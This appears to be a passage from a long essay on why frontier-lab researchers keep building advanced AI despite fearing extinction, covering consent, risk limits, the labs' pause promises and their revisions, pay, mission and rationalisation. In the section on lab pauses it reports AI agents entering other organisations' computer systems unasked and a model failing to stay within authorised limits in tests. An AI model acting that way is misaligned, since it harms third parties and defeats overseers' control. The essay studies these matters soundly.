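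In Bostrom's comparison with surgery, the patient decides whether to take the risk, but a lab that builds superintelligence takes it on behalf of eight billion people, most of whom have never heard of the project. Häggström thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion about his own employer, writing that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk".

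Häggström suspects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. Some people with terminal illnesses would surely accept a much higher risk. Defenders of the gamble can reply that delay also harms people without their consent, since people dying of cancer haven't agreed to wait for a cure. This is a good reason to ask both groups, but it doesn't entitle a company to choose for them.

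Regulators often have to decide how much risk an industry may impose on people who haven't agreed to it, and they allow far less than lab researchers think AI poses:

- **Aircraft.** American and European regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.
- **Reactors.** The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one serious core accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and such an accident need not kill anyone.
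- **Industry in general.** Britain's safety regulator treats a 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year as the most that an industrial activity should normally impose on any member of the public.

A 10% chance of extinction within a decade is about 1% a year, roughly 100 times the British limit. A regulator could reasonably accept more risk from superintelligence than from a power station, because the benefits might be much larger. But the regulator would make that decision publicly and be accountable for it. It would also have reason to be stricter about a danger that threatens everyone at once. Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and he notes that many people would disagree.

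### Would AI successors be worth it?

A few people think human extinction might not be a tragedy if AI systems took our place. On this view, what matters is that minds go on thinking, discovering and enjoying their existence, whatever they are made of. If AI systems were conscious and lived better lives than people, they could be worthy heirs, much as children outlive and replace their parents.

Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that succession to AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting it. The physicist Max Tegmark has described a party at which Google's co-founder Larry Page called digital life the natural next step in evolution and accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for favouring humans. Neither Sutton's talk nor Tegmark's story shows that Sutton or Page would accept the killing of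 everyone alive in exchange for AI successors.

The futurist David Wood describes a discussion at a 2024 AI summit about whether it would be unethical to prevent future sentient AIs from existing, given that people can already imagine them. This argument is easy to confuse with the argument that AIs should replace humans, but someone could believe that sentient AIs ought to exist without wanting them to replace anyone.

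The successor view seems to be rare among lab staff, but the evidence is little more than Sun's impression. Nobody appears to have surveyed lab staff about it, and people who hold it have an obvious reason to keep quiet.

Even someone who accepts the view should hesitate to build superintelligence now. Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system is conscious, so a system that killed everyone might leave a universe with no conscious beings. If developers can't yet control such a system's goals, they also can't ensure that those goals would be worthwhile. The comparison between AI successors and children also fails if the successors kill the people who created them.

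### What chance would be too high?

Anyone who says the benefits are worth the risk should be able to say roughly how much risk would be too much. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on alignment at OpenAI, is one of the few people who have done so. In 2023 he defined his "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and said it might be as high as 2%.

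Jones and Bostrom also give limits, but these depend on particular assumptions and aren't promises to stop. The heads of the frontier labs don't appear to have published a maximum risk they would accept. Amodei has put the chance of things going really badly at 25% and described the benefits at length, but without a limit, readers can't tell whether he would still go ahead at 50%. Researchers who share Aaronson's limit and Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% can't defend their work by pointing to its benefits, because their estimate is at least five times the risk they would accept.

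## If there is a point at which to stop, why not now?

Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone can still be comfortable building this year's model. Hubinger considers the risk from present models low. On this view, the danger comes from later models, and the lab will stop when its models reach a capability threshold, a level of ability it has named in advance. Amodei made a looser version of this promise in November 2026. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he wrote that he believes people can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

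Believing that the lab will stop before its models become too dangerous lets a worried researcher keep working there. If the lab will stop in time, she is only helping with the harmless part of the project, and she doesn't have to decide yet whether the whole project is acceptable. She can also argue that a later pause is worth more, because safety researchers learn more from stronger models. That is a reasonable answer to "why not now?", but it assumes that the lab will recognise the danger point before passing it and will then stop. Companies have made promises like this for years, so we can check what happened to them.

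### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In 2018, OpenAI promised to help a careful rival that was close to building AGI, and gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

The clause is less precise than it sounds, because OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and how likely it is to succeed. The clause also never applies to a company that believes it is ahead. OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that the "AGI era" had arrived. If so, Anthropic looks like an obvious candidate for OpenAI's help, but OpenAI went on competing with it.

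### Anthropic's promise to pause

Some of Anthropic's early investors apparently believed the company had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, but Anthropic later did so. Carlsmith thinks the company was genuinely reluctant to push the frontier, since it made sacrifices to hold back. He distinguishes giving up a sincere reluctance from breaking a promise.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was much more explicit. It set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which specified the protections models would need at each level of ability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's central promise, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic can't keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

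Staff used this promise to answer critics. Defending a later revision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky conceded that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them in this way. When he asked whether the company had broken its word about not advancing capabilities, they told him to hold it to the scaling policy instead. He was recalling private conversations, but Karnofsky's admission supports his account. The exchange is some of the best evidence that the promise to stop later made people more comfortable with the work they were doing at the time.

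Odysseus couldn't untie himself, whereas Anthropic can change its policy with its board's approval. The changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records eight revisions by July 2026, including these:

| Date | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help no longer triggers stronger safeguards, only more testing |
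| March 2025 | Drops the promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model |
| February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause |
| April and July 2026 | Rewords the threshold for AI that automates AI research |

The May 2025 change came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers it was guarding against at this level didn't depend much on theft.

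In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explained why it had dropped the promise to pause. It wrote that if one developer stopped while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the company didn't lower any of its existing protections. Even so, Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

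Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. If it is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its close competitors have strong safety measures, it will wait until it matches them. It makes no such promise for the situation it fears most, a close race against at least one careless rival, where it says only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

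### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, sorts models' dangerous abilities into levels. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development of a model at the top level, Critical, until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protections.

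On 18 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its safety framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. On 1 September OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model. It limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Cyprus Mail reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told journalists at the launch that understanding exactly what models can do "gets harder" as they improve.

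OpenAI can fairly say that the threshold made it more careful. But a researcher who had expected the top level to mean "stop" saw it lead to a few weeks of extra precautions and a restricted release. The restrictions also mostly guard against misuse by customers and do little about a model acting on its own inside the company, which is what people who fear extinction worry about.

### Times when the labs did stop

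In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without anyone asking them to. Both companies then stopped some of their work:

| Company | Start | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August (announced on the 18th) | Some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes | Two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August |
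| Anthropic | August (announced on the 31st) | Some higher-risk reinforcement learning and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI | 20 September | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic | November | Pretraining of its next flagship model | Until January at the earliest |

On 28 September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was also shelving the public release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

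Decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic count against the view that labs will never stop for safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources from frontier training to safety in August. OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 staff to safety work while the model was delayed.

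But the pauses were short, and OpenAI's came mainly after something had gone wrong. They were also compatible with rapid progress. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 August. Shelving Astra kept it from the public, but a company can still learn from a shelved model or use it in research.

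Each company also decided for itself when to start again. OpenAI resumed on 1 October after tightening security and blocking internet access, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Three weeks later, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

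The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* similarly complains that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The blogger accepts that the company moved something, because it had already disclosed the delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. METR's team inside Anthropic may also be able to check the dates.

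### Ten small steps

A person who agrees to a series of small risks can end up taking a total risk she would never have accepted. Suppose a researcher would accept at most a 10% chance of extinction in return for the possible benefits of superintelligence. Her lab expects to reach it through ten increasingly capable models, each with a 2% chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. The whole project therefore carries a risk of about 18%, and she would refuse it if it were offered to her all at once.

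But her manager only ever asks about the next model. A 2% risk is far below her limit, so she agrees ten times.

| Before step | Risk of that step | Risk of all the steps still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 18.3% |
| 3 | 2% | 14.9% |
| 5 | 2% | 11.4% |
| 6 | 2% | 9.6% |
| 8 | 2% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 2% | 2% |

She goes wrong in the first five steps, when the risk still ahead is above her limit and she looks only at the next model. If the benefits arrive only at the end, then from the sixth step onwards she is right to continue by her own standard, because she can't undo the risks she has already run and the remaining 9.6% is within her limit. So a researcher who puts off deciding whether to stop at step three may find at step six that she has a good reason to continue.

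The real risk is probably spread less evenly. Most people who fear extinction think nearly all of it comes with the last few models. If they are right, the earlier models are fairly safe, and stopping before the last few would avoid most of the danger. This is the best argument for waiting, but it requires people to know when they have reached the last few models.

### Why companies move the line

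A company sets a threshold for stopping long before it expects to reach it, and stopping has become expensive by the time it does. When Anthropic first promised to pause, it was a private company with little revenue. By November 2026 it had public shareholders and, according to Tech Trenches, had warned them that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". WPXI reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day. Investors might react very differently to a halt with no end date.

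Rivals also catch up with a company that stops. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For the same reason, Anthropic's remaining promise to delay while it is ahead can't bind it for long. If it stops with a three-month lead, rivals will catch up in about three months, and the promise will no longer require it to wait.

People can also disagree about whether a model has reached the threshold. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic set the threshold for automated AI research at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By July 2026 it had replaced this with a threshold that could be met in either of two ways. Its models could be able to replace its entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress could be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help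 from AI, plausibly because of automation. The threshold would not count as crossed if AI's help merely offset a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", or turn into something measurable.

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason. That sounds close to Anthropic's threshold, but the threshold covers progress in capabilities as a whole and compares it with the pace before AI contributed much, while METR looked only at well-specified tasks and compared them with the previous year. People with the same data could disagree in good faith about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic, which might have to delay if it had, makes the decision.

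Later that month, OpenAI proposed a simpler measure called perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance every time has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. OpenAI would use it, along with other tests, to set limits for the whole industry. But Pachocki acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between labs and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

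### Learning or giving way?

A company can have good reasons to change a threshold. In 2023, Anthropic was making rules for models that nobody had built yet, so some of its guesses were bound to be wrong. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings from more than two years of using it. It has also made some rules stricter. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

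The reason a company gives for a change can help show whether it has learned something or given way to pressure. In 2024 Anthropic revised its judgement about danger, saying that models able to copy themselves, at the level it had first considered, would not need the stronger safeguards after all. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that for its change in February 2026, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic didn't claim that powerful models had turned out to be safer than it expected. It may sincerely have changed its mind about whether pausing alone does any good, but it already had competitors and hardly any regulation when it made the promise.

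A binding threshold would need a measure that outsiders can check and a written consequence, such as a halt to all training above a certain size. Someone other than the company would have to decide when a model had reached the threshold and when work could resume. The company couldn't be allowed to rewrite the rule while training a model that would trigger it. The rule would also have to cover rivals, or each company could abandon it for the reason Anthropic gave. Such a rule would sometimes stop a harmless model, because the developer couldn't overrule it.

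Both companies now ask for parts of this. Amodei wants a law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they cross each threshold, but leaves open who would enforce this. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI wrote in September, argues that developers should have to document a frontier model's safety before continuing its reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases, the structured arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries, "an aspirational north star".

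Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic a few months before it dropped its promise to pause. He had already written that relying on such policies has limits because companies can revise them, especially as the stakes of competition rise. He hopes Anthropic would drop out of the race at the right moment, but doubts it because of "all the commercial and institutional momentum to the contrary". His essay doesn't specify how to recognize that moment, and one reader asked him how. Researchers who are counting on their lab to stop could answer that question before the next model arrives, and decide what they will do if the lab carries on.

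## How much do curiosity, pay and a sense of mission count?

Fascinating work, enormous pay and colleagues who say they are saving the world make it easier for researchers to keep waiting for a lab to reach its stopping point. Researchers admit to these motives more often than they defend them. The motives don't weaken a good argument for the work. But if they are the main reason people stay at the labs, refuting the argument about the race would persuade few of them to leave.

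### "Technically sweet"

In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on whether Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, could keep his security clearance. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), an edited transcript of the hearing, includes his best-known remark about why scientists build weapons: "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." He added that scientists argue about what to do with it only after it works.

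Oppenheimer was explaining why opposition to the hydrogen bomb had faded. In 1949 he had advised against a crash programme, partly because nobody knew whether the proposed design would work. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one that clearly would. That answered the technical objection, but not any moral one. Hans Bethe, who had also worked on the atomic bomb, testified that he and his colleagues started thinking about the moral implications only when the bomb dropped on Japan. Other scientists were less absorbed in the work. About three weeks before Hiroshima, Leo Szilard and dozens of colleagues petitioned the president to restrict the bomb's use.

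Geoffrey Hinton made a similar admission about AI at the Royal Society in 2015, when Nick Bostrom asked him why he did the research if he expected political systems to use it to terrorise people. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. This is unusually good evidence about motive, because he mentioned the standard justifications and said they weren't his real reason. But he was worried about political misuse and didn't expect human-level AI for decades, so his position differed from that of a researcher who thinks his own work could kill everyone within ten years.

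When people used to ask Geoffrey Hinton how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he would paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark. McNicoll's *Geoffrey Hinton* repeats a newspaper's observation that "he does not say that anymore". By the time Hinton left Google in 2023, he no longer thought the danger was distant. Instead of paraphrasing Oppenheimer, he told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't, as Fortune (2023) reported. He also said that part of him regretted his life's work.

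Hinton was right to call it an excuse to say that somebody else would have done the work, and the excuse is weaker for him than for almost anyone else in the field. He took up neural networks in 1972, when few researchers believed in them. Somebody else might have succeeded eventually, but for years hardly anyone was trying. The journalist Robert Wright (2026), who interviewed Hinton in 1983, remembers him as an exuberant advocate for an unorthodox research programme.

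Coxon's curiosity was more ordinary. He won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a teenager, and at first pretraining felt to him much like other mathematics. An enjoyable problem can keep someone from thinking about what the solution is for. But mathematicians can find enjoyable problems in many places, so curiosity better explains why they find the work absorbing than why they do it at a frontier lab. It does explain that choice for a researcher who wants to know what the next model will be able to do, because only a few companies have the computers to find out.

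### What it costs to leave

Some AI researchers earn as much as professional athletes. Renbarger and Weber (2026), in *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar*, reported a claim that Cursor, which makes a coding app, lured an intern with a $20 million package. They wrote that start-up investors now had to worry about founders leaving for $100 million job offers. Those are extreme cases. In late 2025, a commenter replying to Joe Carlsmith's essay about joining Anthropic put the company's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000.

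Much of the pay comes as company shares, which usually vest over time, meaning that staff must stay for a set period to keep them. Suppose a researcher joins with shares worth $2 million that vest evenly over four years. If she leaves after two years, she gives up half of them, worth $1 million at the original price, or $5 million if the company has become five times as valuable. Investors value a lab more highly as its models improve, so the amount she would lose by leaving can be largest when she is most worried about the risk.

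Even a tiny stake in Anthropic or OpenAI would now make someone rich. *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'*, a September 2026 report in the Israeli newspaper Globes, gave market estimates of up to about $2 trillion for Anthropic and more than $1 trillion for OpenAI.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he said the money barely affected his decision. The timing supports this, since someone who cared a great deal about money would have waited the extra two months. But he still had his OpenAI shares, so quitting was easier for him than for someone whose only savings were shares about to vest.

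Carlsmith was franker than most about wanting the money. He planned his finances so that he could afford to leave, but he also told a critic in a reply that he hadn't refused Anthropic's shares because the amount was too large to turn down casually. He mentioned donations, but also security, freedom, helping his family and perhaps having children.

Donations make it harder to separate pay from a wish to do good. According to one Anthropic employee, the company has promised to match relatively early employees' donations of shares to charity three to one, on up to half of their equity. An early employee who donates $1 million in shares can therefore direct $4 million to charity, including charities that try to prevent an AI catastrophe. Someone could stay for the money and sincerely intend to give most of it away.

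Pay is still only part of the explanation. If Cursor can offer an intern $20 million, the best researchers could become rich without training the most powerful models. Pay can explain why people don't leave for a university or a charity, but not why they choose a frontier lab over other technology companies.

### Is a warning more credible from someone with shares?

In November 2026 the political scientist Rob Reich asked Coxon at Stanford why he was keeping his OpenAI shares. "I like money, bro," Coxon replied, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, and agreed it was "blood money". Reich suggested Coxon would have more moral credibility if he gave it away. Coxon said he would donate it if he thought that would change anything. He hasn't disclosed how much he owns.

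People disagree about whether owning shares makes a warning less credible because they disagree about how warnings affect the share price. Someone who thinks the labs exaggerate the danger to look more powerful will put more trust in a speaker with no shares. Coxon appealed to this view when he told Mills he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* likewise argued that a warning is harder to dismiss when the person giving it has sacrificed money. But if warnings frighten investors, a speaker who owns shares is risking his own money, which should make him more credible.

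The evidence on how warnings affect share prices is mixed. Globes reports that soon after Coxon's thread, Sam Altman ruled out listing OpenAI on the stock market in 2026, mainly because of growing concern about AI safety. That meant shareholders such as Coxon had to wait longer before they could sell easily, though OpenAI may have planned the delay anyway. Anthropic went ahead with its listing, and its shares rose on the day Amodei announced that training would slip. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a warning will raise or lower the share price, so a speaker who owns no shares has an advantage with the public. Inside a company, though, colleagues may listen more to someone who would lose money alongside them.

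OpenAI once used shares to discourage criticism directly, through the exit agreement that Kokotajlo refused to sign. *The New York Times* put the vested shares he was risking at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. After the terms became public, Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, but people deciding whether to sign couldn't have counted on that. Kokotajlo's refusal is stronger evidence of sincerity than Coxon's early departure, because Kokotajlo was prepared to lose wealth he already had, while Coxon gave up shares he hadn't yet earned.

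### Saving the world at work

Both companies describe their work as a service to humanity. OpenAI's 2018 charter says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and Anthropic says its mission is to make sure the world gets safely through the transition to transformative AI. An engineer who accepts this can think of fixing a data pipeline as a small part of protecting everyone, regardless of what the pipeline is used for.

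Coxon heard more urgent language from colleagues at Anthropic. He told WIRED that they used the words "endgame" and "crunch time", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He said they expected Anthropic and its competitors to decide humanity's fate within a year or two. This is one former employee's account, but it fits what Hubinger and Amodei have said publicly about how fast AI is advancing. Coxon also partly shares his colleagues' view of the company. He called it "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, according to Gonzales (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

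A sense of mission seems to affect what work people are willing to do. In 不懂经's summary of the New York Magazine interviews, Coxon describes Anthropic staff who call themselves "ants" and quickly switch roles when the company needs them to, even if the new work has lower status and interests them less. People motivated only by curiosity or prestige wouldn't do that. Presumably they kept their salaries and shares, though, so their willingness to switch isn't evidence that they would give up money for the mission.

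Newport thinks many of these people see themselves as prophets trying to bring about a Messianic age. Coxon's account only partly fits this, because he also describes a lot of internal debate, with staff writing essays to argue their case. He complained that the debate changed so little. He said that if both people are polite enough, one can tell the other that they are about to push the world towards destruction, and then both hang up the Zoom call.

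A company with this mission could have many worried employees because the mission attracts worried people, or because it reassures people who would otherwise leave. The evidence that it attracts them is stronger. Coxon moved to Anthropic for its reputation for safety, and some of the eight people New York Magazine interviewed had joined a lab because they knew about the danger. The mission did not reassure Coxon, who still had a "feeling of impending doom" after switching from training models to safety research a week before he resigned, the Free Press Journal reports. He may be unusual, since people whom the mission reassures have less reason to resign. To find out how common such people are, someone would have to ask recruits how worried they are before they join and again a year later, and ask the same questions of people who turned down an offer.

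People who leave also lose their place in the project. Kokotajlo recalled a researcher telling him he was nothing now and asking who would protect him. Someone who expects superintelligence soon may fear facing it as an outsider, with no access to the models and no idea what the labs are about to do. That fear could keep people at a lab even if they no longer believe in its mission.

A researcher who believes it is "crunch time", and that the next two years will decide everything, has little reason to plan around shares that take four years to vest. But a researcher who puts the risk of extinction at, say, 20% still thinks she will probably live to spend the money, so she can fear extinction and also care about her shares.

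### What would tell these motives apart?

If pay keeps people at a lab, more of them should leave just after their shares vest. Suppose 120 people leave a lab in a year, which would be about ten a month if vesting made no difference. If 30 left in the month after a large vesting date, pay probably affected when about 20 of them went. That wouldn't show that the money had kept them there for years, since someone who has already decided to quit may wait a few weeks for a large payment.

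The companies have the records needed for this test, and press reports are a poor substitute. Mills wrote that the researchers who had left other labs over safety had "presumably" done so after their stock vested. In NDTV's retelling, most of them had "cashed out their stock first". Neither report gives a vesting date for any of them.

A move to a lower-paid safety organisation is more informative, especially if the person leaves unvested shares behind. Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR, and Miles Brundage left OpenAI and founded AVERI, an independent auditing organisation. But some people move to better-paid jobs. Renbarger and Weber describe Daniel Gross as leaving Safe Superintelligence, a company he had co-founded to build superintelligence safely, for a large payday at Meta. A few well-known cases can't show which direction is more common. We would also need to know what each person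 gave up, which they rarely disclose.

The most revealing group may be people who are already rich and keep working. Google paid $44 million in 2013 for the company Hinton had started with two students, and he worked at Google for the next ten years. He can't have needed the salary, which fits his remark about the sweetness of discovery. Many more people are now in his position. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares, and Anthropic's listing will let many of its employees sell theirs. If most of those who could afford to retire keep working, they aren't staying because they need the money, though they could still be staying for the mission, the interest of the work, their status or a wish for more money. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish how many staff leave after selling shares and what kind of work they did, without naming anyone.

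Coxon told Reich that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research. He added that returning to a lab was "not completely out of the question".

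## Are the stated reasons rationalisations?

A researcher can stay at a lab for the pay or the fascinating problems and sincerely believe that she stays to prevent extinction. She would then be rationalising, which means giving a reason she believes for a choice that something else explains. Because she isn't lying, evidence that lab staff sincerely fear AI can't rule out rationalisation.

Psychologists have several theories of how people come to terms with acting against their beliefs. Cognitive dissonance, diffusion of responsibility and moral disengagement seem to fit the labs best, though the evidence for them is weaker than one might expect given how well known they are.

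### Cognitive dissonance

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when two of their beliefs, or a belief and an action, conflict. Leon Festinger, who set out the theory in 1957, thought people often relieve the discomfort by changing the belief, since they can't undo the action.

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, tested this on 71 male students at Stanford. (This was James Carlsmith, not the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.) Each student spent half an hour loading spools onto a tray and emptying it, then another turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then pretended that an assistant hadn't turned up, and offered some students $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant, who was secretly working for him, that the tasks were fun. Afterwards, an interviewer who didn't know what each student had been paid asked how enjoyable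 the tasks had really been, on a scale from −5 to +5.

| Group (20 students each) | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Told nobody that the tasks were fun | −0.45 |
| Said so for $20 | −0.05 |
| Said so for $1 | +1.35 |

The students who got $1 seemed to have persuaded themselves. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $20 was a good enough reason to tell a small lie, so the students who got it had little need to justify the lie to themselves. In their theory, dissonance depends on D/(D + C), where D is the total weight of everything that clashes with the action and C is the total weight of everything that supports it. If D is 6, a small reward with a weight of 2 gives a dissonance of 6/8, or 75%, while a large reward with a weight of 18 gives 6/24, or 25%.

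Cognitive dissonance theory predicts that the best-paid researchers deceive themselves least. An engineer earning $550,000 a year can explain staying by the salary and doesn't need to believe the work is saving the world. An idealist who took a pay cut to join a lab's safety team needs that belief much more. People may also believe whatever is in their financial interest, but that is a different mechanism, and the $1 experiment is not evidence for it.

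The experiment's result is fragile. Festinger and Carlsmith left out 11 of the 71 students, including some who refused the money and two who told the woman the truth. Seven of the 11 were in the $1 group. Students who refuse to lie are probably also hard to persuade, so leaving them out could have exaggerated the effect.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran a far larger test, with 4,898 recruits at 39 laboratories. They adapted a 1983 experiment in which 30 students wrote essays, some of them against their own views, rather than repeating the one with spools and pegs. At most laboratories, students argued for higher tuition fees. The experimenters simply told some of them to write, and reminded others that they were free to refuse. A third group wrote about something neutral.

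According to the theory, students who felt free to refuse should have changed their minds more, because they couldn't blame the experimenter for what they wrote. Vaidis and colleagues found no such difference. Support for the unpopular policy averaged 2.60 among students who were told they could refuse and 2.66 among those who weren't. Both averages were somewhat higher than the neutral group's 2.14, so arguing for the policy did make students like it slightly more.

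Discomfort doesn't seem to have caused that change. Students who argued against their own views felt more conflicted than the neutral group, but among those free to refuse, the most conflicted ended up liking the policy less. Vaidis and colleagues mention the simpler possibility that people who have to think up arguments find some of them convincing.

That could easily happen at a lab. Coxon described colleagues at Anthropic who write essays to argue their case, and a manager who explains the race argument to every job candidate would repeat it many times. The effect in the replication was only about a quarter of a standard deviation, but it came from a single essay that took at most five minutes. The experiment doesn't show whether years of repetition would have a much larger effect.

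In *When Replication Fails*, a reply to critics, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) agree that they haven't disproved the theory. Even the students who got no reminder felt moderately free to refuse, so the two groups may have been too alike. But most earlier experiments had fewer than 25 people in each group, which makes their large effects hard to trust. Sleegers and colleagues also warn that the theory could become impossible to refute. If people don't change their opinions, a defender can always say they relieved their discomfort some other way, for example by deciding the matter was trivial.

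The same problem arises with Hubinger, who puts the risk of extinction above 10%. A believer in dissonance theory can say that he protects himself by exaggerating the value of his safety work. If he had put the risk at 0.1%, the believer could say that he had lowered his estimate to protect himself. If the theory fits both estimates, we can't use it to determine whether he is rationalising.

If dissonance does change beliefs, the people it has changed most may be those who no longer worry at all. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that most of nearly 4,000 AI researchers were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios. They may be right, and nothing suggests that most of them once feared extinction and talked themselves out of it. Still, anyone who suspects worried researchers of rationalising has at least as much reason to suspect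 those who aren't worried.

### Diffusion of responsibility

In 1964 *The New York Times* reported that 38 people watched a man murder Kitty Genovese and did nothing. The story was badly exaggerated, but it led two psychologists to ask whether people help less when they know others could help.

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put each student alone in a room to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker, who had mentioned that he was prone to seizures, began to choke and beg for help. The students couldn't find out what anyone else was doing.

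| Others who seemed to be listening | Students tested | Reported the seizure before it ended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% |
| Four | 13 | 31% |

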